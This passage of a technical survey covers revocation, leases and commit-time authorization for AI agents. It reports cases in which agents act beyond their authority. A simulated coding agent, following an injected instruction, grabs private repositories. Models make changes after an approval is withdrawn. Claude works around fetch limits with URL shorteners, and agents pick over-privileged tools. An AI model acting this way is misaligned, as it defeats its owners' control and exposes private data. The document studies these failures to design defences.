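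Some actions are also more dangerous than others. Parkinson and colleagues therefore deduct from an agent's budget for every minute it holds a leased permission, at higher rates for more powerful permissions, and withdraw all its leased permissions when the budget runs out. They illustrate this with a small simulation of a coding agent that reads a malicious instruction and starts requesting access to private repositories, one a minute. It gets access to eight before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The budget runs out about 18 minutes after the first request, at least 42 minutes before any of the leases would have expired.

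By then the agent has had access to each repository for between 11 and 18 minutes, which is long enough to read its contents. It cannot publish them because a separate rule bars any agent that has read both untrusted text and private data from writing anywhere public.

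## What must a service check before it carries out an agent's action?

A deadline, a cap on the number of actions or a budget ends an agent's authority only if the service that carries out the agent's calls checks it. Suppose agent A holds token 33 for the order file, and A's principal withdraws the permission without naming a successor. Because no successor receives a higher token, the store can't reject A's calls by comparing token numbers and must check something else.

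### Fencing without a successor

The principal can put an expiry time in the permission, and the store checks that time against its own clock at every request. The permission then expires without another message to the store, but a slow clock prolongs A's authority, and the principal can't end it early this way. The principal can also start a new epoch, 34, and tell the store to refuse requests from earlier epochs. This needs no clock and takes effect as soon as the message arrives. But if a partition cuts the principal off from the store, A can keep writing under epoch 33 until the partition heals. A store that checks both the time and the epoch refuses A as soon as either check fails.

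*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an epoch check of this kind. The epoch number rises by one whenever an agent's authority widens or narrows, and the enforcement point refuses any request whose number isn't current. The check runs just before the action, so it also catches an outdated number in a cached token or in a request that has been queued for an hour. An agent whose request is refused can ask for a new decision. Even an agent that has just gained a permission must do this for its waiting requests, because their numbers are out of date too.

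A service must check more than a token's signature before it carries out an agent's action. In *AgentCap* (2026), anyone who can verify the issuer's signature can confirm offline what a token permits, but before each call a gateway also checks that the token hasn't expired or been revoked and that some of its budget remains. It then compares the agent, action and resource with those in the token.

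The service has to check both that the permission has not been revoked and that the data has not changed while the request was waiting. As with fencing tokens, the check has to be part of the same atomic step as the action. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a dispatcher that checks only for revocation. The dispatcher passes every cancellation test but fails every test in which the data changes during the wait.

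### Why an unchanged file is not enough

The opposite mistake is to check only the data. If the principal withdraws A's approval after A reads version 7 of the order file, the withdrawal doesn't change the file's version. The store finds version 7, as A's request expects, and accepts the write even though A is no longer approved. The store controls the version and the principal controls the approval, so either can change without the other.

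Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a rule called commit-time authorization to cover both. A service may apply a change only if at least one complete justification for exactly that change is valid in the same atomic step. A justification can have five parts:

- **Grant.** Someone with the right to approve the change has done so, and the approval still stands.
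- **Premises.** The facts behind the approval, such as the file's version, still hold.
- **Dependencies.** Any earlier steps that have to come first have finished.
- **Binding.** The request has the same target, operation and content as the approved change.
- **Eligibility.** The part of the workflow that makes the request may still act.

Every policy must require the grant and the binding, and the service's owner decides which of the others apply.

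A service must check that all the claims it relies on to allow an action belong to the same justification. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the owner issues approval 4 for the new version but later revokes it, leaving approval 3 in force. A service that checks separately for a live approval and an approval of the current version will find approval 3 for the first check and approval 4 for the second, although no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro's monitor avoids this error by requiring every claim to specify the justification it belongs to.

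Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories for approval faults, since fixed, in three agent products: Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five of them, the product still relied on an approval after something had changed. For example, OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product ran something the approval had never covered, such as the same command with different arguments. Better expiry would not have helped in those 12 cases. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common either fault is among agents generally.

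### A reservation that outlives the approval

If one service keeps the approvals and another keeps the file, the store can't freeze the approval record while it writes. Santos-Grueiro therefore uses a short, single-use lease called a reservation:

1. The approval service checks that the approval still stands. It then issues a reservation that names the exact change, the file's version, an expiry time and a number that no other reservation has.
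2. The agent's request carries the reservation to the store.
3. In one transaction, the store checks the reservation, makes the change and records the number as used. It refuses any later request with that number.

If the principal withdraws the approval after step 1, the reservation still works until it expires. Santos-Grueiro proved, using the proof checker Lean, that the store can accept a reservation at most

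τ + 2ε

after its issue, where τ is its lifetime and ε is the most by which either clock can differ from true time. Suppose the approval service issues it at true time t. Its clock then reads at most t + ε, so the expiry time is at most t + ε + τ. The store accepts the reservation until its own clock reaches that time. If that clock is ε slow, the true time is by then t + τ + 2ε. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to a tenth of a second, the change could still happen 10.2 seconds after the issue. The services can avoid this wait by making reservations revocable or by committing the change jointly, but they then have to be able to reach each other at that moment.

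In a test with separate approval and ticket services, five AI models prepared changes to a ticket whose version stayed the same throughout. The table shows what the ticket service did, and each entry covers 15 runs.

| Owner withdraws the approval | Version check only | Version and approval checked before the write | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Makes the change | Makes the change | Makes the change |
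| Before the last check | Makes the change | Refuses | Refuses |
| After the last check | Makes the change | Makes the change | Refuses |

In the bottom row, the approval service refused to issue the reservation because the owner had withdrawn the approval after an earlier check. In these runs, the owner never withdrew approval between the time a reservation was issued and the time it was used. If the owner had, the reservation would still have let the change through, as the formula allows.

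A short lifetime limits this risk but lets more reservations expire unused, the same trade-off as in choosing any lease term. With 16 processes changing separate records at once, about 96% of changes finished within 0.1 seconds and nearly all within 0.3 seconds. When all 16 tried to change the same record, only one succeeded. Its write made the version in the other 15 reservations out of date, so a longer lifetime wouldn't have helped them. The machines were all in one cloud zone, and machines farther apart could need longer lifetimes.

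### Do agents stop when their authority ends?

A service would have fewer actions to refuse if agents noticed by themselves that an approval had lapsed. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 tasks that change records in small local services. The instructions permitted a change only while the owner's approval and the conditions under which it was given still held. Partway through each run, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent received no signal, a notice, or a tool for checking the current status. The table counts runs in which the agent finished its task by making an unauthorized change, on services that didn't check whether the change was still permitted.

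| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's filter against cyber misuse refused its other runs.

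The results in the first column are partly due to the experiment's set-up. In 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, nothing the agent could read would have revealed the change. In the other 14, it could have found out by looking again, but GPT still made eight unauthorized changes and Sonnet nine. The status tool helped only agents that used it, and GPT checked the status after the change in 34 runs, compared with 12 for Sonnet.

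Notices worked well for the three strongest models, but a notice has to arrive before the agent acts. In 12 of its 15 unauthorized runs, Qwen sent its write together with the preparatory call, before any notice could reach it. Some agent software gives even a careful model no chance to react. LangChain, a widely used framework, shows the current state when a model requests a change, waits for a person to approve the change, and then makes it without checking the state again. In 23 runs where the owner changed something during that wait, LangChain made 28 unauthorized changes. Matching runs with an added check at the service made none.

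A second study had agents fix two old bugs in Requests, a Python library, then test the code and publish it through a release service. GPT, Fable and Sonnet made 12 runs in which the owner silently revoked permission to publish to production after the agent had read the approval. When the service checked only the state of the code, the agents published to production in all 12 runs. When it also checked the grant in the same step, they did so in none of 12. In 11 of those runs the agent published to a staging area instead, under a separate permission mentioned in its instructions, and in one it stopped. The 12 unauthorized releases are to be expected when the service doesn't check the grant. It is more useful to know that the check blocked none of the 12 permitted releases and usually left the agents a way to continue.

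All the code these three models published passed its tests, including the unauthorized releases. Success scores can also hide unauthorized actions. On three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard test for agents, four of the five models completed every run after a late revocation, and the official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final database.

### Permissions that end with a subtask

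*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, which ends a coding agent's permission when the work that required it is done. Before the agent starts, a written contract lists the files the agent may use immediately, those it may ask for later, and the events that end each later permission.

In one example, an agent has to pass a timeout setting from one file to another:

1. It begins with access to the first file and its test.
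2. It asks for the second file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file, the permitted kind of use and the current epoch.
3. It reads and edits the second file through the handle.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO closes the epoch before it considers the agent's next request.
5. If the agent presents the old handle again, PORTICO refuses it.

The closing event has to come from a trusted source, such as tests that PORTICO started itself. The agent can't extend its access by writing that it isn't finished. The scheme doesn't need a clock, but an agent that never finishes the subtask keeps the handle until the run ends or somebody revokes it. A deadline would also end access in that case.

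Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs of one test. When the agent then tried to read the extra file again, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. In six scripted attempts to write through an old handle, PORTICO allowed none and the other version allowed all six. Six runs with a live model, covering file changes, version control and network access, showed the same difference. Because the two versions differ only in revocation, these results confirm that revocation works as designed. They don't show how often an agent would misuse an old permission on its own.

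Withdrawing permissions early also stops some legitimate work. In 185 runs of ordinary coding tasks, agents completed 161 under PORTICO and 180 under a fixed list of permissions, although with the fixed list they sometimes went outside the task's scope. In runs on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 tasks with PORTICO and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some contracts withdrew a permission too soon, and some agents didn't ask for a new one.

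In a system that handles several requests at once, a permission can end while a call is under way. Such a system has to check the handle again immediately before the call takes effect, or revocation will stop only new calls. PORTICO avoids this problem by handling one request at a time.

### What is still alive after the agent stops

Work already under way is the main obstacle to stopping a long-running agent. Cancelling a run doesn't reliably stop its actions, as Khan found, and Zhu and Wang list what each of the usual signs of a stop can leave alive:

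| What the operator sees | What may still act |
|---|---|
| The task service acknowledges a cancellation | Work in progress, delegated tasks and messages already sent |
| The agent's process exits | Remote tasks, queued jobs, timers and credentials given to others |
| The issuer revokes the agent's token | Other credentials derived from it, and requests that services have already accepted |

An agent's action can still take effect after an operator cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. Suppose the agent has already put a job in a queue and reserved some stock with a supplier. A remote worker can then take the job from the queue and turn the reservation into an order.

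Services also differ in how they treat queued work. In a test of *Nexus* (2026), a system that runs agents across several devices, the owner removed an agent's permissions after the agent had queued a read. The system carried out the read under the old permission but checked a later write against the current ones. Using the old permission may be acceptable for a harmless read, but information can't be recalled once the recipient has it.

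Stopping an agent can start new work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal, or heartbeat, from the agent. In Deochake's design a missing heartbeat ends a child agent's authority, but here it would trigger an action. The operator has to disable that task before stopping the agent.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel requests it has already submitted. If a purchase times out and the operator then withdraws the permission, the agent can't retry, but the first attempt may have succeeded. The system should count the item as possibly bought until the seller confirms what happened. If several agents share a purchase limit, each has to reserve its part in one atomic step before buying, so that two agents can't both claim the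 last item.

A payment service can usually recognize a repeated request by its number, but this is less reliable when an agent sends the requests. After a timeout, the agent may change its plan, split the order or use another tool, so its second attempt has a different number.

### The cut, the fences and the verdict

Zhu and Wang propose a procedure for establishing that a withdrawn authority can have no further effect. They call the result root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original grant from which all other permissions in a task derive.

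1. **The cut.** A central ledger retires the root's current epoch. From then on nobody can issue or widen a permission under it. The same step fixes the list of services the work can reach and of messages still on their way between them.
2. **The fences.** Each of those services learns of the cut and begins to refuse requests that depend on the old epoch. This can't happen everywhere at once, so a service may still accept an old request between the cut and its own fence. It has to give a receipt for each one.
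3. **The accounting.** Every job, credential, timer and message under the old epoch has to end, meet a fence, appear on a receipt or move to another valid authority. Each message has its own identifier. Without one, the sender could report an empty outbox and the receiver an empty inbox while the message was in transit between them.
4. **The verdict.** A separate program examines the evidence and returns one of three answers.

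The answer is "quiescent" if every item is accounted for and every fence is in place. It is "not quiescent" if the evidence shows something still active, such as an unfinished job. If evidence is missing or contradictory, the answer is "indeterminate", and missing evidence does not make it "quiescent" however long the service waits.

The third step matters when agents share work. A remote worker may be acting for two principals. If either could authorize the job alone and one withdraws, the job can continue, but only after the system explicitly moves it to the other's current grant. If the job needed authorization from both, it has to stop when either withdraws.

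Zhu and Wang tested the procedure with a worker process that already had an action scheduled when the controller intervened. The worker always acknowledged the cancellation and then attempted the action.

| What the controller did | Late action |
|---|---|
| Cancelled only | Accepted in both runs |
| Cancelled and made the cut, without a fence | Accepted in the only run |
| Cancelled, made the cut and set the fence | Refused in both runs |
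| The same, followed by a restart of the ledger | Refused in the only run |
| The same, with a second process holding an old copy of the ledger | Refused in the only run |

The cut stopped new permissions, but only the fence stopped an action the worker already had permission to take. These were small tests on a local ledger, with harmless records in place of real actions, so they demonstrate the logic but don't show that any commercial service supports it. A verdict of "quiescent" doesn't undo anything a service accepted before its fence.

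### Services that do not check

Commit-time authorization, PORTICO and root-scoped quiescence all assume that every action they are meant to control passes through a component that checks it. If the agent can reach the order file another way, such as by using a password it found in a configuration file, the store can accept a write that no monitor has checked. Santos-Grueiro excludes tools that bypass PORTICO from its guarantees, and PORTICO refuses any shell command it can't classify unless someone explicitly approves it.

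A service may also check a credential that allows more than the user did. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, and the system records this correctly, but the credential it issues says only that the agent may send mail. The mail service correctly verifies the credential, but it would also deliver the summary to Bob. The restriction has to reach the mail service, or something in front of the service has to enforce it.

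If a service can't check expiry or epochs, a gateway in front of it can, as with fencing tokens. This works only if the operator keeps the service's password in the gateway, where the agent can't get it. The gateway's guarantee ends when it forwards a request, unless the service also offers a way to cancel it.

*When Does Authorization End?* (2026) examines whether a provider's controls can prevent an old permission from leading to any action while still allowing the required work to finish. Some providers offer no status query, no fence, no reliable expiry and no final receipt. An outside observer then can't tell whether the service still has a late action pending, so Zhu and Wang's procedure has to return "indeterminate". The operator can withhold such a service from agents whose authority must end by a set time, or allow only actions that would do no harm if they arrived late.

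## Which lease guarantees fail when the holder is an AI agent?

Even if every service that agent A can reach checks A's lease at every call, the lease guarantees less than it did for worker A. The designers of lock services assumed that a holder obeys its deadline and that a program that keeps renewing still has a valid claim. They also assumed that a right stays with the program that received it, that the program doesn't change, and that the store can refuse or repair whatever arrives late. An AI agent can break all of these assumptions even when every clock is right and every message arrives.

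### An agent that looks for another way

The timing proofs for leases assume that the holder obeys its deadline. That is reasonable for an ordinary worker, which is programmed to stop. An AI agent chooses each step based on its goal and what it has just read, so it may respond to a refusal by trying something else. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using URL shorteners to get around limits in its fetch tool.

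A check at the service solves this only if every route to the resource passes through that check, which Parkinson and colleagues call the most demanding of their assumptions. Their example is a coding assistant that uses an older type of GitHub token. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarize one repository's open issues, but the token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. Ending a lease on the two tools achieves little if the assistant can still use the token.

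Agents often choose a tool with more privileges than the task requires. In a 544-scenario test that Parkinson and colleagues cite, six of 11 agents did this in more than 30% of cases, even though a less privileged tool would have been enough.

An agent that keeps asking also takes up the service's and its owner's time. Parkinson and colleagues therefore multiply the price of each new permission by a factor that grows with the agent's recent requests, including refused ones. In their simulated attack on a coding agent, this factor rises from 1.16 at the first request for a private repository to 2.97 at the eighth. It falls again once the requests stop.

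### What a heartbeat proves

In V, a workstation asked for an extension because a program had just tried to read the file, so the request showed a current need. Chubby's library and etcd's Go package renew in the background for as long as the client runs. These renewals show only that a process is running and connected. This is usually enough for a lock, which protects the work the process is doing.

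An agent's authority depends on what its principal wants. Automatic renewal limits that authority after a crash or a partition, but the heartbeats continue even if the principal has cancelled the project, changed jobs or forgotten about the agent. In Deochake's design the heartbeats come from the parent, so services can detect when the parent stops. However, a parent program can keep signing heartbeats long after anyone wants the work done.

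The alternative is to renew the lease only when the principal makes a fresh decision. If each decision is valid for D hours, A's authority ends at most D hours after the last one, even if all the software keeps running. This takes up the principal's attention. With 20 agents and a D of one hour, the principal has to make 160 decisions in an eight-hour day, or one every three minutes. Raising D to eight hours reduces that to 20 decisions a day.

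Frequent requests may also make the decisions less careful. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't show how many users approved without reading. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines.

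The two kinds of renewal fail in opposite ways when the principal is absent:

| Situation | Automatic renewal | Renewal by decision |
|---|---|---|
| The principal is away and still wants the work | The work continues | The work stops within D hours, perhaps half-finished |
| The principal is away and no longer wants the work | The work continues until someone intervenes | The work stops within D hours |
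| The agent's parent crashes | The authority ends after one short term | The authority can last up to D hours |

A principal can combine two leases, much as Yin and colleagues combined a long lease and a short one for web pages, and let the agent act only while both are valid. Parent heartbeats could renew a 40-second lease, and the principal could renew an eight-hour approval once a day. The agent would then lose its authority within 40 seconds of the parent stopping, plus clock error, and within eight hours of the principal's last approval. It would also stop if the principal still wanted the work but was away for more than eight hours, so the principal would need to choose a longer approval or name a deputy.

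Parkinson and colleagues combine requests so that the owner has fewer decisions to make. In their simulated attack, an agent whose task is only to summarize issues asks for more private repositories than its budget allows. The owner receives one request for 22 repositories instead of 22 separate prompts, which makes it easier to see that something is wrong. If the owner doesn't answer within 30 minutes, the request lapses and counts as refused.

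They also recommend that the credential issuer write the explanation from its own records. An agent that has read a malicious instruction could write a persuasive but false explanation.

If an agent keeps needing the same permission, their design suggests that the owner consider making it permanent. It doesn't do so automatically, because repeated use doesn't show that the agent can safely hold the permission all the time.

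### One item, two purchases

A lock service ensures that all valid leases on a resource belong to the same owner. But an agent can delegate its authority, and someone can copy the agent together with its credentials.

Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that is allowed to buy one item and lets two other agents buy one each. Every check of their credentials succeeds, but together they can buy two items.

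Copying an agent can also defeat a fencing token. Suppose someone copies agent A while it holds token 33. Both copies read the file of 100 orders, and each adds an order and writes back 101 orders. The store refuses only tokens lower than the highest it has received. Since both copies send 33, it accepts both writes, and the second write erases the order added by the first. Fencing tokens only distinguish a new grant from an old one, so they can't separate two holders of the same grant. The store could catch the second write by checking the file's version, or the grantor could give each copy its own identity and token.

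Zhou and Zhang's atomic reservations prevent the double purchase. A shared counter could handle them as follows:

1. Before buying, an agent asks the counter for one unit. In one atomic step, the counter checks that a unit is available and marks it as reserved.
2. The agent sends its order to the seller with the number of the reservation.
3. If the seller confirms the purchase, the counter marks the unit as bought. If the seller confirms that the purchase failed, the unit becomes available again.
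4. If the seller doesn't answer, the unit stays reserved.

At every moment,

available + reserved + bought = limit

The agents therefore can't exceed the limit, as long as none of them can buy without a reservation and the seller fills each numbered order at most once.

Letting reservations expire prevents a crashed agent from holding a unit forever, but it can bring back the late-write problem. If agent A's reservation expires while its order is still on the way, agent B can reserve the same unit, and the seller may fill both orders. Expiry is safe only if the seller refuses orders whose reservations have expired.

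The counter must also be linearizable, and an agent that can't reach it can't buy. Dividing the limit in advance avoids this, as with counts of actions, but a limit of one item can't be divided.

Parkinson and colleagues attach a shared budget for permissions to the owner's chain of credentials, so an agent can't get a larger budget by starting sub-agents.

Even when the total is correct, permissions can be combined in harmful ways. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that splits into two branches, one allowed to read sensitive data and the other allowed to send data outside. Together, the branches can send the sensitive data outside, although nobody authorized that. A service has to check the complete action, including where the data came from and where it is going.

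A shared counter is easiest to run when one organisation controls all the agents. Reid and colleagues contrast this arrangement with environments that several organisations share under common rules, and with the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. If A delegates a purchase to another company's agent, the limit holds only if that agent, or the seller it uses, also checks A's counter.

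### Is it still the agent the principal approved?

A lock service treats a restarted worker as a new holder. But an AI agent can change a great deal without restarting, for example by storing new instructions in its memory, installing a tool or switching to another model, and its lease continues through these changes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments. The paper recommends a new approval, or at least new limits, after such a change.

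Zhang and Zhang propose two separate checks. When the principal grants the authority, a list called the transition envelope sets out which kinds of change the grant may survive. A ceiling, B, sets out every effect that the grant can ever allow. An external monitor, which the agent can't modify, then applies these rules:

- If a change outside the envelope occurs, the monitor suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action, however harmless that action is.
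- If the grant is still valid, the monitor allows only the effects in the agent's current authority, P, which is always part of B. It can reduce P at any time, but it can enlarge P only if specified evidence supports this.

Suppose A may now read and write the order file, and the ceiling also includes reading the stock file. Passing some tests could let A read the stock file, but no test result could let it send email, which is outside the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang insist on this limit because an agent often produces its own test results and could use them to justify giving itself more power.

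The proof that an agent can't exceed the ceiling is short. Let Req be the set of effects that the monitor finds in a request, and Eff the set of effects the action really has. If the monitor allows the action, then

Eff ⊆ Req ⊆ P ⊆ B

The first step is the hardest to ensure. If a tool keeps its name but starts sending data to a remote service, the monitor may underestimate the effects of a call, and the proof no longer applies.

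Zhang and Zhang list six overlapping kinds of change that a monitor should watch for:

| What changes | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's control | A new model, instruction or skill | Assess the agent again |
| Its capabilities | A new tool or network access | Recalculate its authority |
| Delegation | A new sub-agent | Give the sub-agent narrower authority |
| The phase of the task | From testing code to publishing it | Require a separate permission |
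| What it trusts | Text from a web page becomes a lasting rule | Record the source and review before high-impact actions |
| The safeguards | A weaker sandbox or approval rule | Refuse to continue |

A change of phase, such as an agent moving from testing code to publishing it, is easy to miss because the model, tools and memory can all stay the same. A monitor that ends the lease only when the list of tools changes would not detect it. Ending the lease after any change would catch changes to the agent itself, but would also stop the agent for many harmless updates. Asking the principal before every action would be safer still, but would require the most attention from the principal.

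The proposal is a formal model, and Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often real agents change in these ways or how often their monitor would stop an agent unnecessarily. An agent that updates its memory every few minutes could need as many decisions from its principal as an agent whose approval expires very quickly. The principal can prevent this by allowing routine memory updates in the envelope, but some of those updates may contain a malicious instruction.

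### Successors, copies and restored versions

Some agents modify their own code and produce new versions of themselves. The ledger that Zhu and Wang use to track ancestry gives every version a new number, even if its code is identical to that of an earlier version. It handles a change of version as follows:

- **Replacement.** One atomic step retires the old version and activates the new one. If the system activated the new version first and then crashed, both could act.
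- **Forking.** The successors divide permissions as well as the remaining budget. In the prototype, only one of them can receive any given permission.
- **Rollback.** An operator may restore old code, but the restored agent gets a new number and needs a new authorization. It doesn't recover budget that other versions have spent.

The agent shouldn't keep its own count of actions, because a rollback can reset it. Suppose an agent may make 50 changes and the operator saves a snapshot of it after ten. The agent makes 30 more, and then the operator restores the snapshot. If the snapshot includes the count, the count returns to ten and the agent can make another 40 changes, for a total of 80. A count kept by the service would still be 40 and would allow only ten more. The rollback also doesn't affect a deadline checked against the service's clock.

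A new version can't approve itself either. Someone who isn't under the control of whoever proposed it has to supply evidence in its favour.

Zhu and Wang tested these rules in 32 cases, each run through two command interfaces, and the ledger made the expected decision every time. It also passed tests with crashes at 16 points and with competing requests in 32 orders. They then connected it to a modified version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code, and the ledger refused the old version after the handover. The tests support the logic of the handover, but the prototype doesn't verify who is sending it commands, which a real deployment would have to do.

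### What no service can take back

The store can refuse a late write from worker A, and worker B can often complete or reverse a job that A leaves half-finished. But an agent may send an email, publish a file or give private data to another company, and ending its lease afterwards doesn't undo any of this.

An attempt to stop an action already under way may also fail. Zhu and Wang point out that two common standards for agents, the Model Context Protocol and A2A, treat cancellation as a request and don't guarantee that the work will stop. A refund may reverse a completed purchase, but nothing can make a recipient forget a disclosed secret.

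A shorter lease doesn't prevent this kind of harm, because the agent can do it in the first second. Parkinson and colleagues prove a limit on how much extra authority an agent can hold, which illustrates the difference. Each extra permission has a weight, such as 1 for reading a repository and 3 for writing to it. If the agent's budget is b at the start of a period of T minutes and refills at r units a minute, the sum of each permission's weight times the minutes the agent holds it is at most

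b + rT + Δ

where Δ is any extra budget that the owner grants. With their example values of b = 600 and r = 5 and no extra grant, the limit for an hour is 900. That is enough to read 15 repositories for the whole hour, and the agent might need only a minute to copy each one. The actual limit is usually lower, because their prices rise with risk and repeated requests, but it still limits access and not harm.

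An agent can also retain information after its lease expires. Once A has read a private file, the contents remain in its context, the text the model works from, even after its permission to read the file ends. Parkinson and colleagues therefore let permissions expire but keep a record of what kinds of data the session has involved, which sub-agents inherit. With this record, their rule against publishing private data can stop the simulated coding agent even 15 minutes after it has lost access to the repositories.

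This rule also blocks some legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository. Starting a new session doesn't help if the agent must read the same private code again, so the owner must approve an exception or have a trusted program clean the data first. The rule can't control data the agent has already passed to an unrelated party.

Parkinson and colleagues recommend either banning irreversible actions completely or requiring separate approval for each one. An operator could also hold outgoing messages for ten minutes and recheck the agent's authority before sending them. The delay would let the principal intervene, but only if they noticed the problem in time.

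### Which guarantees carry over

The table assumes that the protected service can check what the agent sends.

| Guarantee | Does it carry over to an AI agent? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| The grantor can pass on an exclusive right without reaching the old holder | Yes | The old lease runs out by itself |
| The service refuses requests from an older grant once it has received a newer token | Yes | The comparison doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour |
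| Authority ends by a set time | On a condition | Every route to the resource checks the expiry, and clock errors stay within a known limit |
| Only one holder can use the right | On a condition | Each copy has its own identity, and the agent can't delegate without the grantor |
| Several agents stay within one total limit | On a condition | They share an atomic counter or divide the limit in advance |
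| A renewed lease reflects what the principal wants | On a condition | Renewal requires a fresh decision, which may be out of date by up to one approval term |
| The holder is still the agent the principal approved | On a condition | A monitor outside the agent detects relevant changes and suspends the lease |
| A restored agent doesn't regain authority it has used | On a condition | The records are outside the agent |
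| The holder stops by itself at the deadline | No | The agent may continue or look for another route |
| A heartbeat is enough reason to renew | No | It shows that a process is running, not that anyone still wants the work |
| The system can refuse or repair whatever the holder does too late | No | Nobody can recall a disclosure or a message that has reached its recipient |
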